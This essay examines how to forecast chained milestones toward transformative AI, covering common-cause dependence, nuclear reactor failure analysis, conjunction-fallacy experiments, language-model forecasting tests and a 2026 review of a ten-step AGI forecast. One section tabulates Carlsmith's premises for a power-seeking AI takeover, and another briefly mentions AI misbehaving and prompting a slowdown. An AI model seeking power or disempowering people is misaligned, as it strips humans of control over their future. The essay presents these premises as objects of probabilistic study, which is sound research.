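The 97% would be right if all five stages could start immediately and run side by side. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described their steps as following one another either in time or only in concept. Robots and chips can be improved before anyone has the right algorithms, but large-scale production of AGI chips has to wait for a design worth producing. A forecaster should work out which steps have to wait for others before assigning probabilities.

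A common cause can also affect how long the stages take. Suppose research is equally likely to be fast, averaging two years per stage, or slow, averaging six.

| Deadline | Each stage's own chance, multiplied | Stages in sequence, four years each on average | In sequence, all fast or all slow (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 65% | 11% | 29% |
| 20 years | 97% | 56% | 61% |
| 40 years | Nearly 100% | 97% | 90% |

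The average stage takes four years in both of the last two columns. An uncertain pace nearly triples the chance of meeting the ten-year deadline, because all the stages might be fast, but lowers the chance of meeting the forty-year deadline, because they might all be slow. Someone who believes a common cause drives AI research should therefore assign more probability to both an early transition and a very late one.

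### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

For a single chain, uncertainty about the milestones' probabilities changes the estimate only if several steps share it. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each of five milestones has a 90% or a 30% chance. A forecaster who can't see the coins should give each milestone 60% and the whole chain 7.8%, exactly as if the chances were known to be 60%. The answer in the investment example was 30% because a single toss decided the chances for all five.

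Uncertainty matters in another way when there are many attempts. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations when there are so many stars, a question the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950. People often approach it through the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Most users choose a single best guess for each factor.

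Sandberg and colleagues used a simplified example with nine factors to show what can go wrong when multiplying best guesses. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying the nine best guesses gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing intelligent life. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

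They then drew each factor at random from its whole range, multiplied the results and repeated this many times. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of cases. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but much of that average comes from a minority of very crowded galaxies. The median is only about 9, and in about a quarter of cases the expected number is below one (own calculation).

Sandberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in researchers' published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations, 64% of which were above 100. They then made new estimates by choosing a published value for each factor at random and multiplying the values. The new estimates had an average of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% were below one. They concluded that anyone who takes these researchers' views seriously should put the chance that people are alone in the galaxy at about one in three.

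This is the same effect as a common cause. The nine factors vary independently of one another in the simplified example, so a single star's overall chance is one in a billion whether or not the forecaster is certain of their values. But all the stars share these factors, so if one factor is tiny, it is tiny for every star. An empty galaxy requires 100 billion failures, which looks impossible only if the failures are independent.

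When many groups attempt the same milestone, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on how their chances are related. Suppose 20 companies each have a 20% chance of building a machine that improves itself. If their chances are independent, there is about a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all use the same approach, and there is a 20% chance that it works for all of them and an 80% chance that it works for none, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 20% (own calculation).

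### What happened in nuclear engineering

Engineers who study nuclear accidents have dealt with dependence for decades. A reactor has backup systems so that a serious accident requires several parts to fail together. If each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. Each added pump lowers the calculated probability further, but one fire, design flaw or careless technician can disable all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

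*Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) examines failures caused by reactor staff. At one type of plant, operators tested three sets of pumps each month, one after another and under the same general procedure. An operator who left the valves closed after the first test was more likely to do the same after the second and third. Here, the influence runs only from earlier tests to later ones.

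The engineer Epler, whom Samanta and Mitra credited with the first article on dependent failures, had "serious doubts as to the usefulness" of calculations that considered only random failures. The Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment published in 1975, tried to allow for dependence. It calculated the chance of a joint failure as if the parts were independent, took the smallest individual probability as the upper limit, and used the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. For five milestones at 60% each, this method would give √(0.078 × 0.6), or about 22%.

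Nobody had a good reason for choosing the geometric mean. The method also assumes that dependence is never negative, since it treats the probability calculated under independence as the lowest possible one. Samanta and Mitra objected that an absurdly low lower limit pulls the estimate down. For example, if four valves each fail once in 1,000 attempts, independence implies that all four fail together once in a trillion attempts. The geometric mean of that figure and the upper limit of once in 1,000 is about once in 32 million.

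A rival method used the beta factor, the share of a part's failures that come from a common cause. Two engineers had estimated from operating records that it was usually between 0.1 and 0.2 for six kinds of component. If a tenth of each valve's failures come from a cause that disables all four, they will all fail together about once in 10,000 attempts. That is around 3,000 times the rate given by the geometric mean (own calculation). Samanta and Mitra doubted that one such factor could describe every kind of failure, but even a rough allowance for a common cause greatly changes the estimate.

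In March 1975, a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled a variety of otherwise independent safety systems, according to Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Seven of the eleven pressure-relief valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

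Lewis and colleagues reviewed the Reactor Safety Study and criticised its "inadequate treatment of common cause failure". They were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but they couldn't say whether its probability of a reactor core melting was too high or too low, because the study also contained errors that raised the estimate. For example, it didn't account for people's ability to improvise during an accident, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done.

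Lewis and colleagues also criticised the study's calculation that the last four valves had a 63% chance of failing sooner than they did. The valves worked by compressed air from a shared tank and stopped when the air ran out, but the study had treated the time of failure as random, with the same kind of distribution as the waiting times in the deadline example. They compared this to treating a car's running out of petrol as a matter of chance. Constant chances are convenient for showing how a deadline works, but someone making a real forecast should use what is known about each stage, such as how many years it takes to build a chip factory.

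Analysts still often choose between the two extremes. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis* that analysts of earthquake risk have long assumed that parts of a plant fail either independently or all together. Engineers can look for common causes in the records of many reactors, but nobody has a record of earlier singularity-like transitions. The experience with reactors is therefore a good reason to consider dependence between milestones, but it doesn't show how strong that dependence is.

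### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster can allow for dependence without a complicated model.

1. Define the event and its deadline, and list only the steps it cannot happen without. If there are several routes, describe scenarios that can't overlap, estimate each one and add them up. The blogger niplav (2024) suggests dividing each scenario further in the same way, into required steps or separate scenarios.
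2. Name the causes that would affect several steps at once, such as investment, war or the general pace of research. Describe two or three ways each might turn out, with a probability for each.
3. Take one of these worlds at a time and go through the steps in whatever order makes them easiest to judge. For each step, assume that the earlier ones have happened, and count only the time that would be left.
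4. Multiply the steps within each world, and only then average the worlds according to their probabilities. Averaging each step first would remove the effect of the common causes.
5. Imagine that the first half of the chain has succeeded, and see what the numbers imply for the rest. If they imply 25% and that seems far too low, change them now.
6. Repeat the calculation with weaker and stronger common causes, and report the range. Lewis and colleagues similarly advised reactor analysts with too little data to state the limits of their knowledge and to give only upper and lower bounds. For the five milestones at 60% each, someone who thinks that good or bad conditions would move each one by between 10 and 30 percentage points should report a range of 10% to 30%.

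## What experiments show about how people judge chains

Forecasters who follow this procedure still have to estimate the probabilities themselves, and people make predictable mistakes when they do. They tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole. When they estimate likely steps one at a time and multiply, they can easily get an answer that is too low.

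### Judging the whole chain

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged a series largely by the probability of the individual events.

Judging a chain by the probability of a single step can mislead people. If 90% of the marbles in a bag are red, the chance of drawing a red marble seven times in a row, putting it back each time, is 48%, slightly worse than a coin toss. Someone who thinks mainly about the 90% will prefer to bet on the marbles over the coin toss. The same habit makes people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things happens. If only 10% of the marbles are red, the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven attempts is 52%, but most people would guess much less.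 People may therefore overrate the chance of the singularity if they picture it as a series of likely steps, and underrate it if they picture several unlikely routes to it.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied a more obvious mistake, which they called the "conjunction fallacy". It is the judgment that two things together are more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible. In the best-known example, Linda is an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

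Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. But when the description was "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of another 75 students still rated the combination as more likely. When students rated each statement on a scale, 82% of those without training in statistics made the mistake, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

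Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, more than three times as high even though the second scenario added a requirement.

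No forecaster answered both questions, so the comparison doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The story about Poland may have made the second group too confident, or it may have reminded them of a route to a suspension that the first group had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman thought people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are, and that the higher conditional probability raises their estimate for the pair. A detailed account of how a singularity would unfold, with a plausible cause for every step, could likewise seem more probable than the claim that one will happen.

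People are less likely to judge a combination more probable than one of its parts if they think about the parts first. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When other students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, the share who made this mistake fell to 31%. It fell to 25% when the question asked about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. Splitting a chain into steps is therefore a good way to avoid overrating a persuasive story.

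### Multiplying the parts

People also misjudge the probabilities of individual steps. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. People overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones, so their answers were closer together than the true figures. Forecasters may do the same with milestones, perhaps because, as Yudkowsky argued, they are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If so, they will underestimate the probabilities of likely steps, and multiplying those estimates will compound the error.

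To see how much this could matter, suppose a chain has five independent, equally likely steps, and people's estimates are always a fifth of the way from the true probability to 50%. For example, they would judge a 90% step to be 82% likely.

| True chance of each step | True chance of all five | Estimated steps, multiplied | Whole chain, estimated directly (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 47% | 72% |
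| 90% | 59% | 37% | 57% |
| 70% | 17% | 13% | 23% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 13% |
| 30% | 0.24% | 0.45% | 10% |

The same drift towards the middle produces errors in both directions. Multiplying gives an answer that is far too low when the steps are very likely, so a direct estimate is much better. When the steps are less likely, multiplying is better because a direct estimate is far too high. This model is crude, especially for tiny probabilities, which people don't always raise to 10%. Slovic and colleagues also studied causes of death, which are all fairly rare, so they didn't show that people's estimates drift towards 50% in particular.

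The model also implies that drift can't explain the low answer that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached with their ten steps. Reversing the drift in each of their estimates would lower the product from 0.4% to about 0.3% (own calculation). The estimates for most of the likely steps would rise, but the estimate for running costs would fall from 16% to 7.5%, which more than offsets those increases. If their answer was much too low, the main reason must be something else, perhaps the other errors that their critics described.

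### Listing alternatives

People's estimates also depend on how much detail they are given about the same event. In one experiment, one group estimated that natural causes accounted for 58% of American deaths. Another group estimated the shares for cancer, heart attacks and other natural causes separately, and gave 18%, 22% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results with *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, by comparing the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis H with the evidence for its alternative A:

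judged P(H) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s is "support", the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Listing the ways H could happen, which Tversky and Koehler called "unpacking", reminds people of possibilities they would have missed. This increases s(H) and so raises the judged probability of H. Unpacking A lowers it.

Unpacking an event into alternatives is different from splitting it into required steps, because a forecaster adds the probabilities of alternatives that can't overlap but multiplies those of the steps. But a list of required steps is also a list of ways to fail, so it unpacks the possibility that the event doesn't happen. For example, if the support for a transition is 3 and the support for no transition is 7, the judged probability of a transition is 30%. If reading about ten obstacles then raises the support for no transition to 12, the judged probability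 falls to 20%. A long chain could therefore make readers more sceptical even if they don't multiply anything. A list of routes to superhuman intelligence could have the opposite effect.

Neither change is necessarily a mistake. More than 90% of American deaths were due to natural causes, so the people who judged the three causes separately came closer to the truth. A list helps if it reminds people of real possibilities they had forgotten, but it misleads them if they give every item too much weight.

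### Whether splitting a forecast makes it more accurate

Few researchers have compared forecasts built from parts (decomposition) with forecasts made directly. In a 2006 review quoted by niplav, Michael Lawrence and colleagues were surprised by how little work had been done in the previous 25 years, and thought that many people who recommended decomposition had done so as an "act of faith". A few experiments did support it. For example, people predicted a series of figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal changes and random variation separately. But Lawrence and colleagues noted that decomposition can make forecasts worse if the parts are harder to judge or less familiar than the whole, or if the extra questions tire people out.

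The psychologist Donald MacGregor and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong reported in 1994 that multiplying separate factors helped people estimate very large and poorly known quantities, but often made other estimates less accurate. This finding is hard to apply to a chain of milestones, because errors in the probabilities are less likely to cancel. Someone can guess a quantity far too high or far too low, but if a step is 97% likely, a guess at its probability can be at most three percentage points too high.

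niplav at first concluded that the evidence for multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events was weak, and gave a 75% chance that a language model would do better without it. An experiment then changed their mind. niplav gave GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In one version, the model had to give a probability and nothing else. In the other, it had to list the necessary factors, estimate each one given the earlier ones, and multiply. The average log score, which is better the closer it is to zero, was −0.439 for the direct answers and −0.206 for the multiplied ones. niplav's best guess was that multiplying does push estimates towards zero, but that the model gained more from having to think carefully about the question.

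The experiment can't separate these two effects, because the model that answered directly had no chance to reason. The low bias might have helped, since only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus turn out "yes". A method that lowers most estimates can therefore score well without any greater insight. But a singularity-like transition might be one of the events that do happen.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company FutureSearch ran a fairer test in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, where both sets of forecasts used web research. For 500 questions about late 2025, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions whose answers would inform each main one. Another model researched and answered them, and Gemini 3 Pro used the answers in its final forecast. Its Brier score (the average squared difference between the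 forecast and what happened, where zero is perfect) improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The researchers gathered the extra information two days later, which may account for some of this small gain.

The forecasts with smaller questions were better calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. They were slightly worse at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. Gemini 3 Pro didn't have to multiply anything. It could treat the answers as evidence and ignore a smaller question that turned out not to matter, which a forecaster with a fixed chain can't do.

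Researchers have also found that language models often break the rules that a chain depends on. One of these is the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event must equal the average of its probabilities with and without a second event, weighted by how likely each case is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven leading models on this law. The most consistent model was about 4.5 times as consistent as the least, and longer reasoning made no difference. When a model's answers remained inconsistent, they were more likely to be wrong. This supports a suggestion by one of Nielsen's readers that forecasters estimate a chain both ways and compare the answers.

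In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), models gave probabilities for market returns, for single outcomes and pairs of outcomes. Their answers were less consistent when the pairs added up to one of the single outcomes, though this arrangement also added a rule that the answers could violate. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that the model Jev answered the original conjunction task correctly in all 500 trials and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. This suggests that its correct answers came from familiarity with the famous puzzle rather than from applying the rule behind it.

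A forecaster also has to know which steps are worth asking about. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast the same event many times and looked for the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. They also asked a model to name these questions in advance. For 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions, its predictions matched the disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. Most of the models were small, and a step can be necessary without being in dispute. But if people have the same difficulty, they could leave the most important question out of a chain even if every step in it is sensible.

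### The same forecasters, asked both ways

The closest thing to a test on a question like the singularity comes from Carlsmith's report on an AI takeover by 2070, which AronT had summarised in five conditions. The full version has a sixth premise, that such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

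| Premise, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of it seeks power and does at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has lost power | 40% | 5% |
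| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall answer was about five times the product of their medians. Such a gap would appear if people overestimate whole chains or underestimate them when multiplying. But it could also appear if every forecaster were consistent, because the median of several products need not equal the product of the medians.

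To test whether people are consistent, each person's direct answer for the whole chain has to be compared with the product of their own step probabilities, because group medians can disagree even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three forecasters judge a chain of two steps. One gives the steps 90% and 30%, another gives them 30% and 90%, and the third gives them 20% each. Their answers for the whole chain are 27%, 27% and 4%, so the median is 27%. The median for each step is 30%, and multiplying these medians gives only 9% (own calculation). Because of the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy, Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying had given them a different answer from the one they would have given directly.

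A third figure comes from another pair of questions, on which the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 6% chance that AGI out of human control would then cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4% (own calculation). This event has a later deadline and a different definition of the technology, so its probability should not exactly match the earlier figures. However, Carlsmith doubted that the definitions could explain why the superforecasters gave his kind of AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2070 but AGI only 40%.

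The chain was more useful for finding out where people disagreed. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the next two. They thought people would probably build dangerous AI, but that it was very unlikely to take over. Someone who saw only the overall answers, 5% and 1%, might have thought the superforecasters doubted that anyone would build it.

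In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith agreed that the multiple-stage fallacy was a concern, but said that a forecaster who doesn't split a claim into parts can fail to notice how many things it requires. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of both how disaster could happen and how it could be avoided. About a year after finishing the report, he raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*.

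### Asking how much an event would change a forecast

Forecasters can also use conditional probabilities without requiring every step to happen. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute report, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate, and what the new estimate would be if each event happened. An event in such a tree only has to make the outcome more or less likely, so the outcome can still happen without it.

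The law of total probability can be used to check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 2% chance and an early warning event a 10% chance. If the forecaster would raise the chance of extinction to 8% after the event, they should lower it to about 1.3% if the event doesn't happen. Raising it to 30% after the event would be inconsistent, because the chance of both the event and extinction would then be 3%, more than the original 2% chance of extinction (own calculation).

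McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting sites. But even the answer to the most informative question in the comparison, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, would remove only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction.

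These figures measure how much people expect to learn, not how accurate their forecasts are. The forecasters also gave some answers in under a minute, and many of the probabilities were very low. McCaslin and colleagues suggested returning to the forecasters as the first questions are settled in 2030, to see whether they change their estimates as much as they predicted. That would test how well people can predict what they would believe after an earlier step had happened, which every chain estimate requires them to do.

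## How the ten-step forecast of 2023 looks at the end of 2026

A forecaster can also check a chain before its deadline by looking at the steps one at a time. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance of arriving by 1 January 2043. The overall forecast is unresolved, with 16 years left, but three and a half years of evidence now bear on several of its ten steps.

The forecasters expected rapid progress, so it doesn't by itself count against their forecast. They wrote in a footnote that they would not be surprised if self-driving cars succeeded commercially within the decade, or if a later model looked brilliant next to GPT-4. An estimate should change only if events have gone better or worse than it already allowed for.

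### Algorithms and learning

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of inventing suitable algorithms at 60%. They thought something fundamental was missing, because AI kept failing in unusual situations and nobody could say exactly what would fix it.

The research group METR has since found a way to measure part of the gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4, the leading model when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, had a horizon of about four minutes (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks,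 and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of tasks that long, so nobody could leave it to do them unsupervised. The measurements are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours early in 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, partly because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge it. When METR (2026) revised its tasks that January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. These uncertainties are small compared with the improvement from minutes to many hours.

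Even people who study the trend have struggled to predict it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose estimate of the brain's computing Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had rejected as too low, predicted that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative" (Cotra, 2026). In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original figure, though it had changed the tasks by then.

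Models do less well when success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They find real work harder than tests as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, a much lower standard than succeeding at half of 27-hour tasks.

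*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures like these to argue that forecasts based on METR's tests greatly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. The level is certainly lower than those forecasts imply, but it is rising quickly. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. The gap does grow if the standard is 80% success, which matters more to an employer.

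The evidence therefore raises the probability of the first step and weakens one reason for the original estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited a 2016 survey in which AI researchers expected machines to take over AI research later than human tasks in general, and took this as evidence against the idea that AI would speed up its own development. METR has since concluded that AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic.

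The second step, that AGI learns faster than people do, started at 40%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders contrasted the chess program AlphaZero, which played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, with the self-driving company Waymo, which had been collecting experience on real roads for 14 years. They expected AI to learn quickly where it can practise easily and a computer can score the result. As Ord observed, AI has since improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where such practice is possible. Choosing a research direction is harder to practise, because it takes a long time to find out whether the choice was good.

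The record has largely matched the forecast, except that more of the work has proved easy to learn than expected. A machine can now learn much of a programmer's work without spending years as a junior programmer. If capable systems arrive earlier, this step also becomes more likely, because they have more time for slow learning. Systems that exist by 2030 will have more than a decade to gain experience before the deadline, though people need 20 to 30 years. The evidence raises the probability of this step, but by less than that of the first, because the forecast requires machines to learn nearly every kind of job.

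### The cost of running AI

The lowest of the ten estimates was the 16% chance that AGI would cost less than $25 an hour to run. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching the same score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

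This price has fallen about six times as fast as the price of computing, so better chips cannot explain most of the drop. Models must be doing the same work with fewer operations, or companies must be accepting less profit on them.

A model answers a science question for four hundredths of a cent, which buys about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations at the $2.50 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for a chip. They believed the brain does that many in less than six millionths of a second. On their figures, a person who thinks about the question for one minute uses about a million times as much computing as the model, even if computing is now ten times cheaper (own calculation). They gave only a 10% chance to the lowest band in their estimate, which was a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computing or less.

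This is good evidence that some difficult mental work needs very little computing, but answering a multiple-choice exam is different from doing a job. A pocket calculator also uses far less computing than a brain, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed for such efficient shortcuts. Companies could also be selling below cost, though the loss would have to be enormous to make much difference to a factor of a million.

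How fast AI prices fall may matter more than their present level. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If the first human-level AI cost $2.5 million an hour, the top of the range that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated for 2023, its price would fall below $25 in about four and a half years at 13-fold a year, or about seven and a half at 4.7-fold (own calculation). An AI that appeared in 2035 at $2.5 million an hour could therefore still meet the $25 limit before 2043. The original estimate did not model how the price of an ability changes after it first appears.

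The cost of achieving a test score leaves out some of the costs of replacing a worker. A reader commenting on the Epoch findings pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts, the software that checks the work, and the person who approves it. These costs may fall much more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI charges $10 to attempt a task, a person's time to check each attempt costs $12.50, and 46% of attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, each completed task costs about $49. Cutting the AI's price a hundredfold would reduce this only to about $27, because almost all the rest is checking. Raising the success rate to 90% at the original price would save more, reducing the cost to $25.

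At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Over an eight-hour day, that is $300 an hour, or 12 times the limit in the forecast (own calculation), for agents that assist the researcher. This isn't a wage, since one person may run many agents at once and OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices. The spending shows that people respond to cheaper AI by using more of it, and that they want the newest models, which aren't cheap yet.

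Training costs also count towards the $25, and for the leading models they have risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. A model that does billions of hours of work can spread these costs across those hours, but one that specialises in a small profession cannot. Even with these reservations, 16% now looks too low, and this step has more direct evidence in its favour than any other.

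### Robots, chips and power

Neither METR's tasks nor Epoch's tests require a body, so gains on them are weak evidence about whether manufacturers can build tens of millions of capable robots a year. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that robots controlled by a single neural network still tripped while walking on flat floors. They still gave this step a 60% probability because they assumed that AGI would help engineers improve the robots. Better software makes that assumption more plausible but doesn't go beyond it. Robot prices and production figures from factories are the evidence that should change the estimate.

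The 46% probability for chips and power should rise if AGI needs less computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered seven possible computing requirements. If the evidence on running costs ruled out the two largest, the average probability across the other five would be 64% (own calculation).

They had also worried that nobody would invest so much without a certain return, but investors have been less cautious. The computing used to train leading models has grown about 3.6-fold a year, largely because companies have spent so much on data centres. The world's chip factories aren't necessarily growing that fast, because companies can also train for longer or buy a larger share of existing chips, though both have limits. Factories are still slow to build, so this step's probability rises mainly because AGI may need fewer of them.

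### Regulation, delays and war

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected governments to regulate heavily once computers could think and talk, and gave a 70% chance that regulation would not derail progress. Governments have begun to set rules for developers of the most advanced models. In January 2026 METR published a guide to these rules for staff at AI companies, covering California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice.

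Requirements for independent audits are developing slowly through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outside evaluators still depend on companies for access. Anthropic has offered six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, but the company removed most of the important evidence from METR's published assessment of Anthropic's research.

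The forecast predicted more regulation, so the arrival of new rules is no reason to lower the 70%. Only rules stricter than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined would justify lowering it, and METR's measurements show no sign that the rules so far have slowed AI down.

The 2023 forecast included a 90% chance that AI itself would not cause a delay, for example by advising people to slow down. More immediately, AI could misbehave and lead its developers to slow down. The ten steps don't make clear whether that would count as regulation or as AI-caused delay. At OpenAI, the time staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew fastest after an incident in July. This moved effort towards safety without stopping other research.

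A disaster could have a larger effect. Paul Christiano, who had criticised the ten-step forecast for being too low and now sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones considers this an outlying view even among people who worry about AI. But anyone who shares it should lower the 90%, since governments and companies might well halt development after such an event. Rapid progress can lower the probability of this step even as it raises the probabilities of the technical steps.

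The remaining steps concern war, pandemics and depression. China has not invaded Taiwan, the event Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared most, and no pandemic or depression has stopped AI progress since 2023. If each risk were constant over the whole period, the years already survived would raise the chances of avoiding derailment from 70% to about 75% for war, from 90% to 92% for pandemics, and from 95% to 96% for depression. Together, these changes would raise the overall estimate by about a tenth (own calculation). The increase for war is probably too large, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that danger to grow as AGI came closer.

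### How one wrong factor spoiled another forecast

Cotra's own forecast, known as "biological anchors", dates from 2020, so there has been more time to test it. She estimated how much computing it would take to train human-level AI, using comparisons such as the computing done by a brain in a lifetime or by all animals over the course of evolution. She then estimated how quickly developers would get that much computing. Her central date was in the 2050s.

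In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast and thought that her date no longer seemed plausible, although most of her method had held up. She was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her large mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for the same result. She assumed about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%, so each unit of computing became three times as useful every year.

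Cotra relied mainly on a study of programs that recognise images. The best program in 2019 needed 44 times less computing than one from 2012 to perform equally well, an improvement of about 70% a year (own calculation). She lowered this rate because researchers could aim directly at an image test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards human-level AI. She said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of her model. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest gains.

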